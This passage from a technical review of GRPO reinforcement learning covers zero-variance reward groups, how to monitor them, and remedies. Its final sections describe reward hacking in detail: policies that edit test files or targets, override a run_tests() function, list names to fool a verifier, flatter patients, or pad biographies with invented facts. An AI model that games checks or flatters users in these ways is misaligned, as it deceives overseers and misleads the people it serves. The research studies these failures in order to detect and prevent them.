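|---|---|---|
| The policy has learned the task | All pass | Harmless saturation |
| The prompt was too easy from the start | All pass | Wasted compute |
| The prompt is too hard | All fail | Wasted compute |
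| The policy samples nearly the same response each time | Either | Wasted compute |
| The parser rejects correct answers | All fail | Fault |
| A hack passes every time | All pass | Fault |

A rising share of zero-variance groups can be a sign of success. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, and the share rose towards 100% as the policies mastered their prompts. The formula predicted the share almost perfectly, which is expected because the simulation uses the same assumptions. If a reliable check confirms that the responses are correct, these groups mean only that the policy can learn nothing more from the prompt with this verifier.

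Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExTra* that the policy over-optimises a narrow set of solutions to easy prompts and loses the variety that helps when a user samples several answers. An all-pass group cannot itself cause this, since it gives no reward-driven update. The narrowing would have to come from earlier mixed groups on the same prompt or from other prompts.

Most of the computing time wasted on a group with identical rewards goes to generating its rollouts. In one run that He and colleagues profiled, generating the rollouts and preparing the inputs took 97% of the computing time, while calculating the loss took under 2%. By the time the group's eight rewards can be compared, nearly all of its computing time has already been used.

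An occasional pass on a prompt that is too hard may be worse than a group of all failures, which leaves the policy unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem on which the policy sometimes wrote only the final answer and happened to be right. One such pass among seven failures has an advantage of +2.65. After the researchers trained the policy on this problem alone for 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

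When sampling diversity is low, the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, so p is close to 0 or 1 and most groups have identical rewards. A lower sampling temperature makes the policy favour likely tokens more strongly. In separate runs by He and colleagues, the rate of groups with identical rewards fell from 46% at a temperature of 0.1 to 8% at a temperature of 1. The 8% figure is far below the rates in their main experiments at the same temperature, which they attribute to different settings, so only the direction of the effect is informative. Varied wording alone does not prevent identical rewards, since eight different valid proofs of the same theorem all receive the same reward.

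A faulty parser can reduce the probability of acceptance to zero even when the policy answers correctly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* lists a failed response that correctly calculates the price of three dozen eggs as 18.00, when the reference answer is 18. If the policy always writes prices with two decimal places and the checker compares strings, every rollout for this prompt fails. A developer who then removes the prompt as too hard hides the parser's fault without fixing it.

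The opposite fault is a hack that the verifier always accepts, such as the lookup table of expected answers from the first section. Once the policy uses the hack in every attempt, it gets the same rewards as on a task it has mastered, and a correct program would score no higher.

### Near-ties with continuous rewards

With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation of a group of eight is either zero or at least 0.331. With rubric or reward-model scores, it can fall in between. Suppose seven rollouts score 0.700 and one scores 0.701. The standard deviation is about 0.00033, and dividing by it gives the higher-scoring rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. GRPO would assign the same advantages to one pass and seven failures, even though the 0.001 difference may be only noise in the grader. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, gives the higher-scoring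 rollout an advantage of only 0.0009.

The small constant that many programs add to the denominator limits this amplification only when the reward differences are very small. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group add up to Gσ²/(σ + ε)², where ε is the constant. This sum stays close to G as long as σ is much larger than ε. It drops to a quarter of G when the two are equal and to less than 1% of G when σ is a tenth of ε. They correctly conclude that a group's contribution vanishes as σ approaches zero, but the contribution shrinks substantially only when σ is close to ε or smaller. With ε = 0.0001, the rollout that scored 0.701 still has an advantage of 2.03.

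Adding a small bonus to a pass-or-fail reward creates the same situation. When every rollout in a group passes, the bonus is the only difference between them, so after normalisation it determines the whole update. Small side rewards have the same effect when every rollout fails. Hu and colleagues, who reward correct solutions for being unlike earlier ones, add their bonus after normalisation to avoid a related problem, since adding it before would distort the contribution of the task reward.

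The usual counts of zero-variance groups also leave out near-ties. He and colleagues count a group as having zero variance if its standard deviation is below 0.000001. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the share of prompts whose rewards vary at all. The group with seven scores of 0.700 and one of 0.701 counts as useful by both measures, so a run with noisy rubric scores can have almost no recorded zero-variance groups while grader noise drives much of the update.

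## How can a run short of learning signal be recognised, and can the signal be restored?

GRPO already computes the standard deviation of every group's rewards, so counting the zero-variance groups costs nothing extra. He and colleagues call their share the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR):

**ACR = number of groups with σ below 0.000001 / number of groups in the batch**

The threshold only allows for rounding errors. A batch of 64 prompts with 20 all-fail groups, 8 all-pass groups and 36 mixed ones has an ACR of 28/64, or about 0.44.

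A batch with 8 all-fail and 20 all-pass groups has the same ACR but needs the opposite treatment. If most of the wasted groups fail, the developer should try easier prompts or check for a faulty parser, whereas if most pass, it makes more sense to try harder prompts or audit the accepted rollouts. Developers should therefore log the two shares separately.

The total zero-variance share can also rise as a policy masters its prompts, because groups in which every answer passes count towards it, so progress can look like decline. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, with groups of eight, in which the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper concludes that the policy does not outgrow the problem, but mastered prompts could also have contributed to the rise. Nie and colleagues tracked the all-fail share separately, and in one of their runs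 it fell from 70% to 10% while the mean reward rose from 0.21 to 0.76, so the policy was clearly passing prompts that it had failed before.

### What TRL and verl log

TRL records the ACR as `frac_reward_zero_std`. Hugging Face defines it as the share of samples whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero, whether the answers are all correct or all incorrect. To separate the two cases, users have to count the groups whose highest reward is 0 and those whose lowest reward is 1. The similarly named `reward_std` can't replace this metric because TRL computes it over the whole batch. If half the groups pass every time and the other half fail every time, `reward_std` is 0.5, the highest possible value for pass-or-fail rewards, even though no group produces an update.

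Several of the experiments below used the open-source library verl, which has a sister project for image generators called verl-omni. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* lists the zero-variance share, again without a split, and the average of the groups' standard deviations. A falling average can give an earlier warning than the share, because a group's standard deviation drops from 0.5 to 0.331 as its passes rise from four in eight to seven, before it reaches zero at eight. These metrics are specific to diffusion training, so they are not evidence that verl logs the same ones for language models.

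Manning recommends watching the standard deviation of the advantages, which in GRPO is determined by the ACR. The normalised advantages in a mixed group have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, and those in a zero-variance group are all 0, so their standard deviation over the whole batch is √(1 − ACR). It falls slowly as zero-variance groups become more common, and is still 0.5 when they make up three quarters of the batch.

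### Does the early rate predict the final accuracy?

He and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, also claim that the ACR predicts how well a run will end. They trained models of five sizes on problem sets of seven difficulty levels with seven group sizes, 245 runs in all, and averaged the ACR over the first 100 steps of each. This early rate correlated with final accuracy on MATH-500 at r = −0.785. The fitted line is

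**final accuracy (%) = 51.4 − 29.6 × early ACR**

An early rate of 0.2 predicts an accuracy of 45.5%, and a rate of 0.6 predicts 33.6%. He et al. suggest using the early rate to spot bad configurations before they waste much compute.

However, the 245 runs mix models of very different ability. A larger model solves more MATH problems before training and also tends to have fewer zero-variance groups, so the early rate and the final accuracy would correlate even if these groups had no effect on learning. The main results of He and colleagues, for six models trained with the same settings, allow a rough check. ACR here is averaged over the run.

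| Model | ACR | MATH accuracy before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.45 | 6.8% | 24.6% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.40 | 31.8% | 58.6% | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 28.0% | 36.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.35 | 63.0% | 68.9% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 60.8% | 65.0% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 68.4% | 72.5% | 4.1 |

Across these six models, the ACR has a correlation of −0.81 with accuracy after training, close to the published figure. Its correlation with accuracy before training, which the ACR cannot have influenced, is even stronger, at −0.92. Its correlation with the gain from training is +0.75, so models with more wasted groups tended to improve more. The sample is small, and weak models have more room to improve, but the pattern suggests that the published correlation largely reflects how good each model was at the start. Correlations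 within each model size would be a fairer test.

The temperature experiment by He and colleagues avoids this problem because it changes only the sampling temperature, and its results contradict the claim. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1, the early rate fell from 0.46 to 0.08. The fitted line predicts an 11-point improvement in accuracy, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 56.0%. Across the six temperatures, the correlation between the early rate and accuracy is +0.77.

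He and colleagues interpret this to mean that a low ACR is necessary but not sufficient. But the run at a temperature of 0.1 had the highest ACR and still beat four of the other five, so a low ACR was not necessary here either. A likely reason is that a high temperature creates mixed groups by adding random errors, from which the policy learns little about a problem. Group size also mattered less than the fitted line suggests. As it rose from three to eight, the early ACR fell from 0.34 to 0.15, but accuracy stayed between 57.0% and 59.6%.

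The ACR reliably measures how much generation a run wastes. It predicts accuracy poorly, and a developer should not treat lowering it as a goal in itself.

### Getting more mixed groups

The simplest remedy is to sample more rollouts per prompt, but doubling the group size doubles the generation work. Generation took nearly all the computing time in the run that He and colleagues profiled, and about half of each training step in the runs that Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) report in *No Prompt Left Behind*.

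The benefit can be large. When Nie and colleagues increased the group size from four to eight, the GSM8K accuracy of their group-mean baseline rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. The gain may have more than one cause, because the policy also trained on more responses per prompt and they lowered the response limit from 256 to 192 tokens to save memory.

DAPO's remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards zero-variance groups and keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. If a share z of groups has zero variance, the program has to generate 1/(1 − z) groups for each one it keeps, which is 1.8 at z = 44% and 50 at z = 98%.

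The second case occurred when Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of hard problems. The policy at first solved only about 2% of the problems in each batch, so dynamic sampling had to generate about 50 times as many groups as it used. It made only 32 updates with 1.5 times as many total rollouts as GRPO, which made 1,056. But the update counts overstate GRPO's advantage, because most of the groups in its early updates provided no learning signal.

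In *LEEPS*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller overhead with two Qwen2.5-Math models. Dynamic sampling generated about twice as many rollouts as GRPO and took 36% to 53% more time. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points for the larger model and 1.0 for the smaller.

A program that predicts which prompts will give identical rewards can skip them before generating any responses. GRESO, an earlier method, skips each prompt with a probability that depends on the prompt's past results. Liang and colleagues propose LEEPS, which draws more candidate prompts than it needs and sorts them into two pools. The exploit pool holds prompts whose latest group had mixed rewards. The explore pool holds untried prompts and those whose latest group had zero variance, because the model may later be able to solve a prompt that was too hard early in training.

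LEEPS samples prompts from the exploit pool in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the prompt's latest pass rate. This equals σ², so LEEPS samples a prompt with four passes in eight 2.3 times as often as one with a single pass.

For the explore pool, LEEPS has to estimate the pass rate. Before training starts, it records the model's internal activations at the last token of every prompt and finds the prompts with the most similar activations. The average pass rate of these neighbours, weighted by similarity, is the estimate â. LEEPS then chooses the prompts with the highest scores:

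**score = (1 − 2|â − 0.5|) / √(n + 1)**

Here n is the number of times the program has already used the prompt. If the neighbours pass half the time, an unused prompt scores 1 and a prompt used three times scores 0.5.

LEEPS divides the batch between the pools so that the expected share of mixed groups stays near a target such as 90%. If 95% of recent exploit groups and 60% of recent explore groups were mixed, LEEPS gives a seventh of the batch to exploration.

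LEEPS raised the average score from 37.0 to 39.2 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.2 to 47.5 for the 7-billion one, with the same number of rollouts as GRPO and about two extra seconds per step. Dynamic sampling used twice as many rollouts and gained less. LEEPS beat two other selection methods by only 1.0 to 1.8 points, a lead that may not hold up in repeated runs.

| Rollouts relative to GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Prompt selection |
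|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.5 | 1.6 (GRESO) |
| Le and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 5.3 | 4.0 (GRESO) |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.2 | 1.0 (LEEPS) |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.1 | 1.0 (LEEPS) |

The figures for GRESO and LEEPS are not directly comparable. Le and colleagues let GRESO generate until it had made as many updates as GRPO, each from a full batch of mixed groups. LEEPS accepts some zero-variance groups in each batch and never generates replacements.

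### Learning from groups in which every rollout fails

Other remedies keep the zero-variance groups and give them a nonzero advantage. The simplest is the Sign advantage that Nie and colleagues tested:

**advantage = 2 × reward − 1**

Every pass gets +1 and every failure −1, whatever the rest of the group did. This requires no extra rollouts.

In the two-response example from earlier sections, where the correct response has a probability of 25%, Sign raises that probability even if all eight rollouts are wrong. Each rollout has an advantage of −1, and the derivative of the wrong response's log-probability is −0.25, so the update is +0.25. This makes the wrong response less likely and, because the two probabilities add up to one, the correct response more likely. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the correct response's probability to 30%.

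A language model can give many wrong responses, so most of the gain can go to other wrong responses. Suppose the correct response has a probability of 1%, wrong response A has 60% and wrong response B has 39%, each with its own parameter. If all eight rollouts are A, the same step lowers A to 41% and raises B to 58%, but raises the correct response only from 1.00% to 1.02%.

On average, pushing failures down still helps. Nie and colleagues prove that, for a prompt with pass probability p, the all-fail groups contribute an expected update of

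**(1 − p)^(G−1) × gradient of p**

This raises p, because groups with unusually many A's and groups with unusually many B's offset each other over time and leave only the small gain of the correct response. The proof assumes no clipping and no KL penalty. It also shows that Sign can do little for prompts that the policy almost never solves, because the gradient of p is usually close to zero when p is close to zero. In the paper's experiments, the small model Qwen3.5-2B scored 17.4% on GSM8K both before and after 200 steps with Sign.

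Pushing down whole rollouts also penalises sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge each step of solutions to 500 MATH problems, and it judged 51.5% of the steps in the wrong solutions to be correct. In a mixed group, the passing rollouts may contain the same steps and offset the penalty, but an all-fail group has no passing rollouts.

The results for Sign are strong on GSM8K and uncertain elsewhere. All the figures in the table come from Qwen3.5-9B.

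| Test | Group size | Group-mean baseline | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, most likely token | 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, most likely token | 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| GSM8K, sampled answers to 200 questions | 4 | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| MATH-500, one run each | 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| MATH-500, three runs each | 8 | 32.3% | 29.3% |

The 45-point lead at a group size of four is an average over seven runs per method, and the worst Sign run (64.6%) beat the best baseline run (30.6%). But when Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens instead, the lead was 8 points. The length and format of the answers may explain much of the difference, as with the untrained model's low score. With groups of eight, the lead on GSM8K shrank to 4 points, and Sign lost in two of three runs on MATH-500.

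The baseline that Nie and colleagues call DrGRPO also has a misleading name, because it divides by the standard deviation. The original Dr. GRPO omits this division, and verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users to switch it off for DrGRPO. Zero-variance groups give no update with or without the division, so the explanation for the baseline's weakness could apply to both versions. The size of the lead over the original Dr. GRPO is unknown.

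### Weighting tokens by uncertainty

RL-ZVP, the method of Le and colleagues, also rewards all-pass groups and penalises all-fail groups, but it gives each token its own advantage. The weight depends on the token's entropy H, a measure of how uncertain the policy was when it chose the token. H is 0 if the policy was certain and 0.69 if it had two equally likely options. With a scaling constant α, the advantages are

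**all-pass group: α × H**

**all-fail group: −α × (highest H in the rollout − H)**

Suppose the highest token entropy in a rollout is 1.2. A token with entropy 0.69 gets an advantage of +0.69α if every rollout in its group passed and −0.51α if every rollout failed. A token the policy was certain about, with entropy 0, gets 0 in the first case and −1.2α in the second. RL-ZVP therefore reinforces uncertain choices most in successful rollouts and penalises them least in failed ones, so that the policy can sample the same approach again. Mixed groups get the usual GRPO advantages.

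The premise is that uncertain tokens are the points where the policy chooses how to proceed. An experiment by Yu and colleagues, which randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution to 2,460 correctly solved problems, supports this. Replacing the most uncertain tokens lowered accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the least uncertain ones.

Le and colleagues report that RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 4.0 points on average over two models and six mathematics benchmarks, with the same number of rollouts. It also beat dynamic sampling and GRESO when those methods had several times as many rollouts. However, the entropy weights only set how much each token contributes to an update whose direction is the same for the whole group, so they do not show which rollout in the group is better.

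### Virtual rewards and the dispute over all-pass groups

He and colleagues propose a different remedy, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO). When a batch's ACR exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and changes during training, AVSPO adds K invented rewards to each zero-variance group. It then recomputes the group's mean and standard deviation and uses them to calculate the advantages of the real rollouts. The invented rewards have no text attached, so they produce no gradient of their own and require no extra generation.

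K, the number of invented rewards added to a group, is the group size times the square root of the ACR (the share of groups with zero variance), rounded up. With 8 rollouts per group, if 9 of 16 groups have zero variance, the ACR is 0.5625 and K is 8 × 0.75 = 6. In an all-pass group, the invented rewards run from 6/7 down to 1/7. The 14 real and invented rewards together have a mean of 0.786 and a standard deviation of 0.295, so each real rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.786)/0.295 = +0.73. In an all-fail group, the invented rewards run from 0.1 down to 0.017, and each real rollout gets an advantage of −0.73.

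The two advantages have the same size because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the invented rewards. AVSPO is therefore close to a weaker Sign advantage that applies only to zero-variance groups. For groups of eight, the size of the AVSPO advantage ranges from 0.35 with one invented reward to 0.81 with eight.

He and colleagues report that AVSPO beat GRPO by 3.7 to 6.1 points across six models, averaged over seven benchmarks. Part of this gain comes from AVSPO harming the models less than GRPO did. On GSM8K, all six models scored lower after GRPO training than before it, and five scored lower after AVSPO. The largest model fell from 89.2% to 71.8% with GRPO and to 77.4% with AVSPO. They also report that AVSPO cut the ACR by about 60%, but this is meaningful only if the ACR is calculated from real rewards alone, because the invented rewards are designed to create a spread.

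In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on all-pass groups and got a different result. They selected about 4,300 MATH problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. When every attempt in a group passed, they added k zeros to the group's rewards before computing the mean and standard deviation. The table shows the average score on eight benchmarks.

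| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with 2 added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with 3 added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, every version tested, with between one and eight added zeros, did worse than plain GRPO, and some did worse than no training. For the smaller model, adding zeros helped slightly. With plain GRPO, a model could still learn something from these problems because it might pass all eight attempts in one group and fail some in a later one. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, about a third of its later groups of eight include a failure.

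The zeros give every rollout in an all-pass group the same positive advantage, whereas the advantages in a mixed group show which rollouts to prefer. Suppose the policy has two correct ways to solve a problem and uses each half the time. If five of eight rollouts use method X and three use method Y, giving them all an advantage of +1 raises the probability of X from 50% to 56% in one step with a learning rate of 1. Accuracy does not change, because both methods are correct. X gained only because it was sampled more often, and the update makes that more likely to happen again. Repeated updates can narrow the policy to one method by chance.

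An advantage shared by every response in a group can still carry learning signal. The update makes responses in an all-pass group more likely and those in an all-fail group for the same prompt less likely, so the comparison is between groups. This only works if the policy sometimes fails the prompt. By the same reasoning as for all-fail groups, the expected contribution of all-pass groups is p^(G−1) times the gradient of p, which vanishes as p approaches 1. On problems that the policy always solves, only the random part of the update remains, and if the passes are hacks, the update reinforces them.

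This could explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues trained only on problems that the model already solved. The problems used by He and colleagues were a mixture, and for the one model where the paper gives the split, all-fail groups outnumbered all-pass groups. The larger RL-ZVP run also began with a policy that failed nearly everything. The gains of AVSPO and RL-ZVP may therefore come mostly from all-fail groups. To test this, researchers could run AVSPO with invented rewards only in all-fail groups, and then only in all-pass groups. The two studies also used different models and benchmarks, so other explanations remain possible.

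### Adding real failures to all-pass groups

Yang and colleagues had more success when they added failures with actual text. For each problem that the model always solved, they told it to write an incorrect solution, and used two such rollouts in a group of eight. This gives each of the six passes an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two failures −1.73. The smaller model's average score was 31.5, compared with 28.9 under GRPO, and the larger model's was 41.2, compared with 38.7.

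They compared this with two ways to produce a failure that take less compute. The first replaced only the final answer of a correct rollout. The second gave the policy the beginning of a solution and had it continue towards a chosen wrong answer.

| How the failures were made | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No added failures (GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Replaced final answer | 27.7 | 33.4 |
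| Continued towards a wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Wrote a whole incorrect solution | 31.5 | 41.2 |

All three methods restore the spread of rewards, but the larger model's scores differ by almost 8 points between them. This is the most direct evidence that a nonzero advantage is not enough and that the content of the rollouts also matters. Replacing the final answer probably hurts because the advantage of −1.73 applies to every token, including the correct reasoning before the answer.

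The average score also rose, from 38.0 to 39.8, when only 40% of the training problems were ones that the model always solved. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from a different family, improved by just 0.7 points. When a policy is instructed to answer incorrectly, its mistakes may differ from those it makes in ordinary attempts, which would limit what it can learn from them.

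## How do language models game their rewards in training?

When the rewards in a group differ, GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring rollouts, including any that hacked the reward. The hacks a policy learns depend on what the scoring method checks.

### Learned reward models

A reward model learns from a limited sample of human comparisons, so it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from that sample. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

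The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

**gold reward = d (α − β log d)**

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1. If α were 1 and β were 0.4, it would peak at a KL divergence of about 20 and return to its starting value at about 148.

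The gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies trained on more comparisons. A KL penalty slowed the policy's movement but did not measurably increase the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked much like stopping training early. Because the gold reward also came from a model, the curve shows how one model's approximation of another fails, and an approximation of human preferences could fail at a different point.

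Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) later proposed a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*, based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL divergence when a policy favours behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. Reward hacking has also appeared in commercial models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists sycophancy and a fascination with goblins among the hacks that OpenAI has reported.

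### Tests that the policy can rewrite

Test suites miss errors on inputs they don't cover. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points to two other defects: a verifier may run only the tests that the policy can see, or it may accept printed output as proof of correctness. If the policy's code runs in the same environment as the tests, the policy may also be able to change them.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment for studying reward hacking. The policy receives some numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The numbers and target are in `solution.py`, and the checking function is in `test.py`. The policy returns edited versions of both files, and its training reward depends on whether the returned test accepts the returned solution. For measurement only, the researchers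 also check the expression against the original numbers and target, so they can count the hacks exactly.

One puzzle gives the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. A trained 3-billion-parameter policy tried three calculations, got 175 from the last one, and changed the target to 175. A 7-billion-parameter policy replaced the checking function with one that always returns True and submitted an empty expression. Neither policy found the solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10.

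Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models with GRPO, using groups of eight. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The other six improved at the actual task, although they had the same loophole.

The result changed when the models first imitated worked examples. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. That model had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, and the cheating solutions that passed made up 1.2% of the data, about 187 examples. After this supervised stage the hack rate was still close to zero, but it rose within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's final hack rate was 96.3% when it always chose the most likely token and 85.0% when it sampled. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and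 repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero.

Some models were less susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked after the same preparation, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that model size plays a part, but they updated all the parameters of the smaller models and only a small set of added parameters in the larger ones, so the training method could also explain the difference.

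The share of hacks in the examples seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment with 2,000 examples, 5% of them hacks, Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80%. Those examples included 100 hacks, fewer than the 187 that had earlier left it below 20%. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the same mixture, well below the 60% that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached with no examples. This may be because the 1,900 correct solutions taught Qwen2.5-3B to solve more puzzles without hacking, but Khalifa and colleagues do not test this.

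The examples may also have taught a particular way to hack. Every hack by the 3B policy, which saw no examples, changed the target, while nearly all of the 7B policy's hacks changed the test. This compares only one model that saw examples with one that didn't, so the difference could also come from the models themselves.

Other groups have reproduced the basic result. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that training with plain RLVR quickly produced the exploit in Countdown-Code. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* retrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different software, and by step 32 a quarter of the model's rollouts were hacks. Most of these hacks changed the target, as in the original experiment.

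#### Replacing the test function

The LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues has a narrower loophole. The prompt contains a programming problem and mentions that `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the policy's code defines its own `run_tests()`, that definition replaces the real one. A response earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3.0 for passing the tests, even if the tests are the policy's own.

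Qwen3-4B learned to use the loophole in all ten runs without a safeguard, which the researchers define as producing more hacks than correct responses. Some replacement functions did nothing but return. Others printed the results without checking them, tested only the easy examples from the problem statement, or contained wrong expected answers that matched the output of the policy's incorrect program. Some responses replaced the tests but also included a program that passes the real ones, so Wong and colleagues do not count them as hacks.

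When hacking began to rise sharply, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and so earned an average of 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.05 for the tests, while a working replacement function earned 3.0 every time. On an easier set of problems, where the untrained model's success rate was 49% instead of 20%, the model hacked in only 60% of runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Hard problems favour hacking because few other answers in the group are correct and earn as much as the hack.

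#### Does the behaviour transfer?

In the LeetCode environment, the policy learned a hack that was not tied to one function name. In an earlier version, trained policies hacked 79% of the evaluation problems, up from close to zero before training, even though the test function had a different name than in training.

To test transfer to other tasks, Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained policies problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, a language model counted those that copied expected values or returned a constant chosen to pass. After the supervised stage and reinforcement learning together, the share of such solutions rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after the supervised stage and 17% after reinforcement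 learning. On LeetCode problems, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

In one HumanEval task, the policy had to find the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. The correct answer in both visible tests was 1, so the policy returned 1 for every n and included a comment about making the test pass. It had used different tricks in Countdown-Code, and Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned a general disposition to exploit proxy rewards.

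The evidence for such a general disposition is limited. The HumanEval prompt has the same two-file layout as the training prompt and also includes a statement that only a passing test earns a reward. A policy that had learned only to make the test pass whenever a prompt has this layout would produce the same results. The grader's labels are also imperfect. Its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

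### Checks of a final answer

An answer check scores the final answer without examining how the policy reached it. This is hard to exploit in arithmetic, because a policy can rarely produce the right number without solving the problem. It is easier to exploit when the task is to explain data and the verifier tests only whether the explanation fits.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied tasks in which the policy sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the directions, so a response that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

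The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with rewards from this verifier and the other with rewards from a stricter one. The stricter verifier renames the trains before applying the rule, so a list of names fails. In the first run, the two verifiers gave similar rewards until about step 250. After that, the ordinary verifier's reward kept rising while the stricter verifier's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. If the reward was all or nothing, roughly a third of the responses were hacks by then. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Each condition had only one run, but the size and timing of the difference make chance an unlikely explanation.

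Finished models use the same shortcut. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only the ordinary verifier, GPT-5 mini gave 83 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 gave 4. Most came from the harder half of the tasks. Some were plain lists, and others were lists worded as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1".

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that they classify as trained without RLVR, and conclude that shortcuts are specific to RLVR. The comparison is weak evidence for this. Three of the eight RLVR entries in their results also had no shortcuts, including GPT-5 mini at its lowest effort. OpenAI does not publish how it trained its models, so the classification of those models is an assumption. Around half the answers from the Ministral models in the comparison group were not valid logic programs, so those models had fewer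 chances to pass by any method. The two training runs are much better evidence that the verifier caused the shortcuts.

### Responses graded by a model

A rubric reward leaves out any quality that its criteria don't cover, and it inherits the grading model's mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) as finding that exploitation of rubrics intensifies over training.

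Wong and colleagues built two environments with model-graded rewards, again with Qwen3-4B. In the first, the policy answers a patient's question, which ends with a suggestion from the patient that is right half the time. A larger model compares the policy's answer with a real physician's. An answer that matches the physician's earns 1.0. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, to imitate a grader biased toward agreement.

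The policy became sycophantic, although a correct answer always earns a higher reward. The researchers call this strategy suboptimal, which is true for a policy that can answer correctly. But they trained on questions that the untrained model answered correctly about 25% of the time. A policy that always agreed with the patient would earn 1.0 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, an average of 0.75. Agreement is therefore the quickest way for a policy that is usually wrong to increase its reward.

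The trained policy also picked up habits that earned no direct reward. It told patients they were absolutely right, validated their worries before answering, and recommended emergency care too readily. When it did mention the correct diagnosis, it sometimes presented that diagnosis as less likely than the patient's own.

In the second environment, the policy writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward adds up scores for the number of facts, the proportion of them that are true, and the quality of the writing. The policy learned to add many invented facts, which raised the first score by more than it lowered the second. The fault is in how the reward combines the scores, so the hack can work even if the grader correctly identifies every false claim.

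### Which verifier errors can a policy learn to use?

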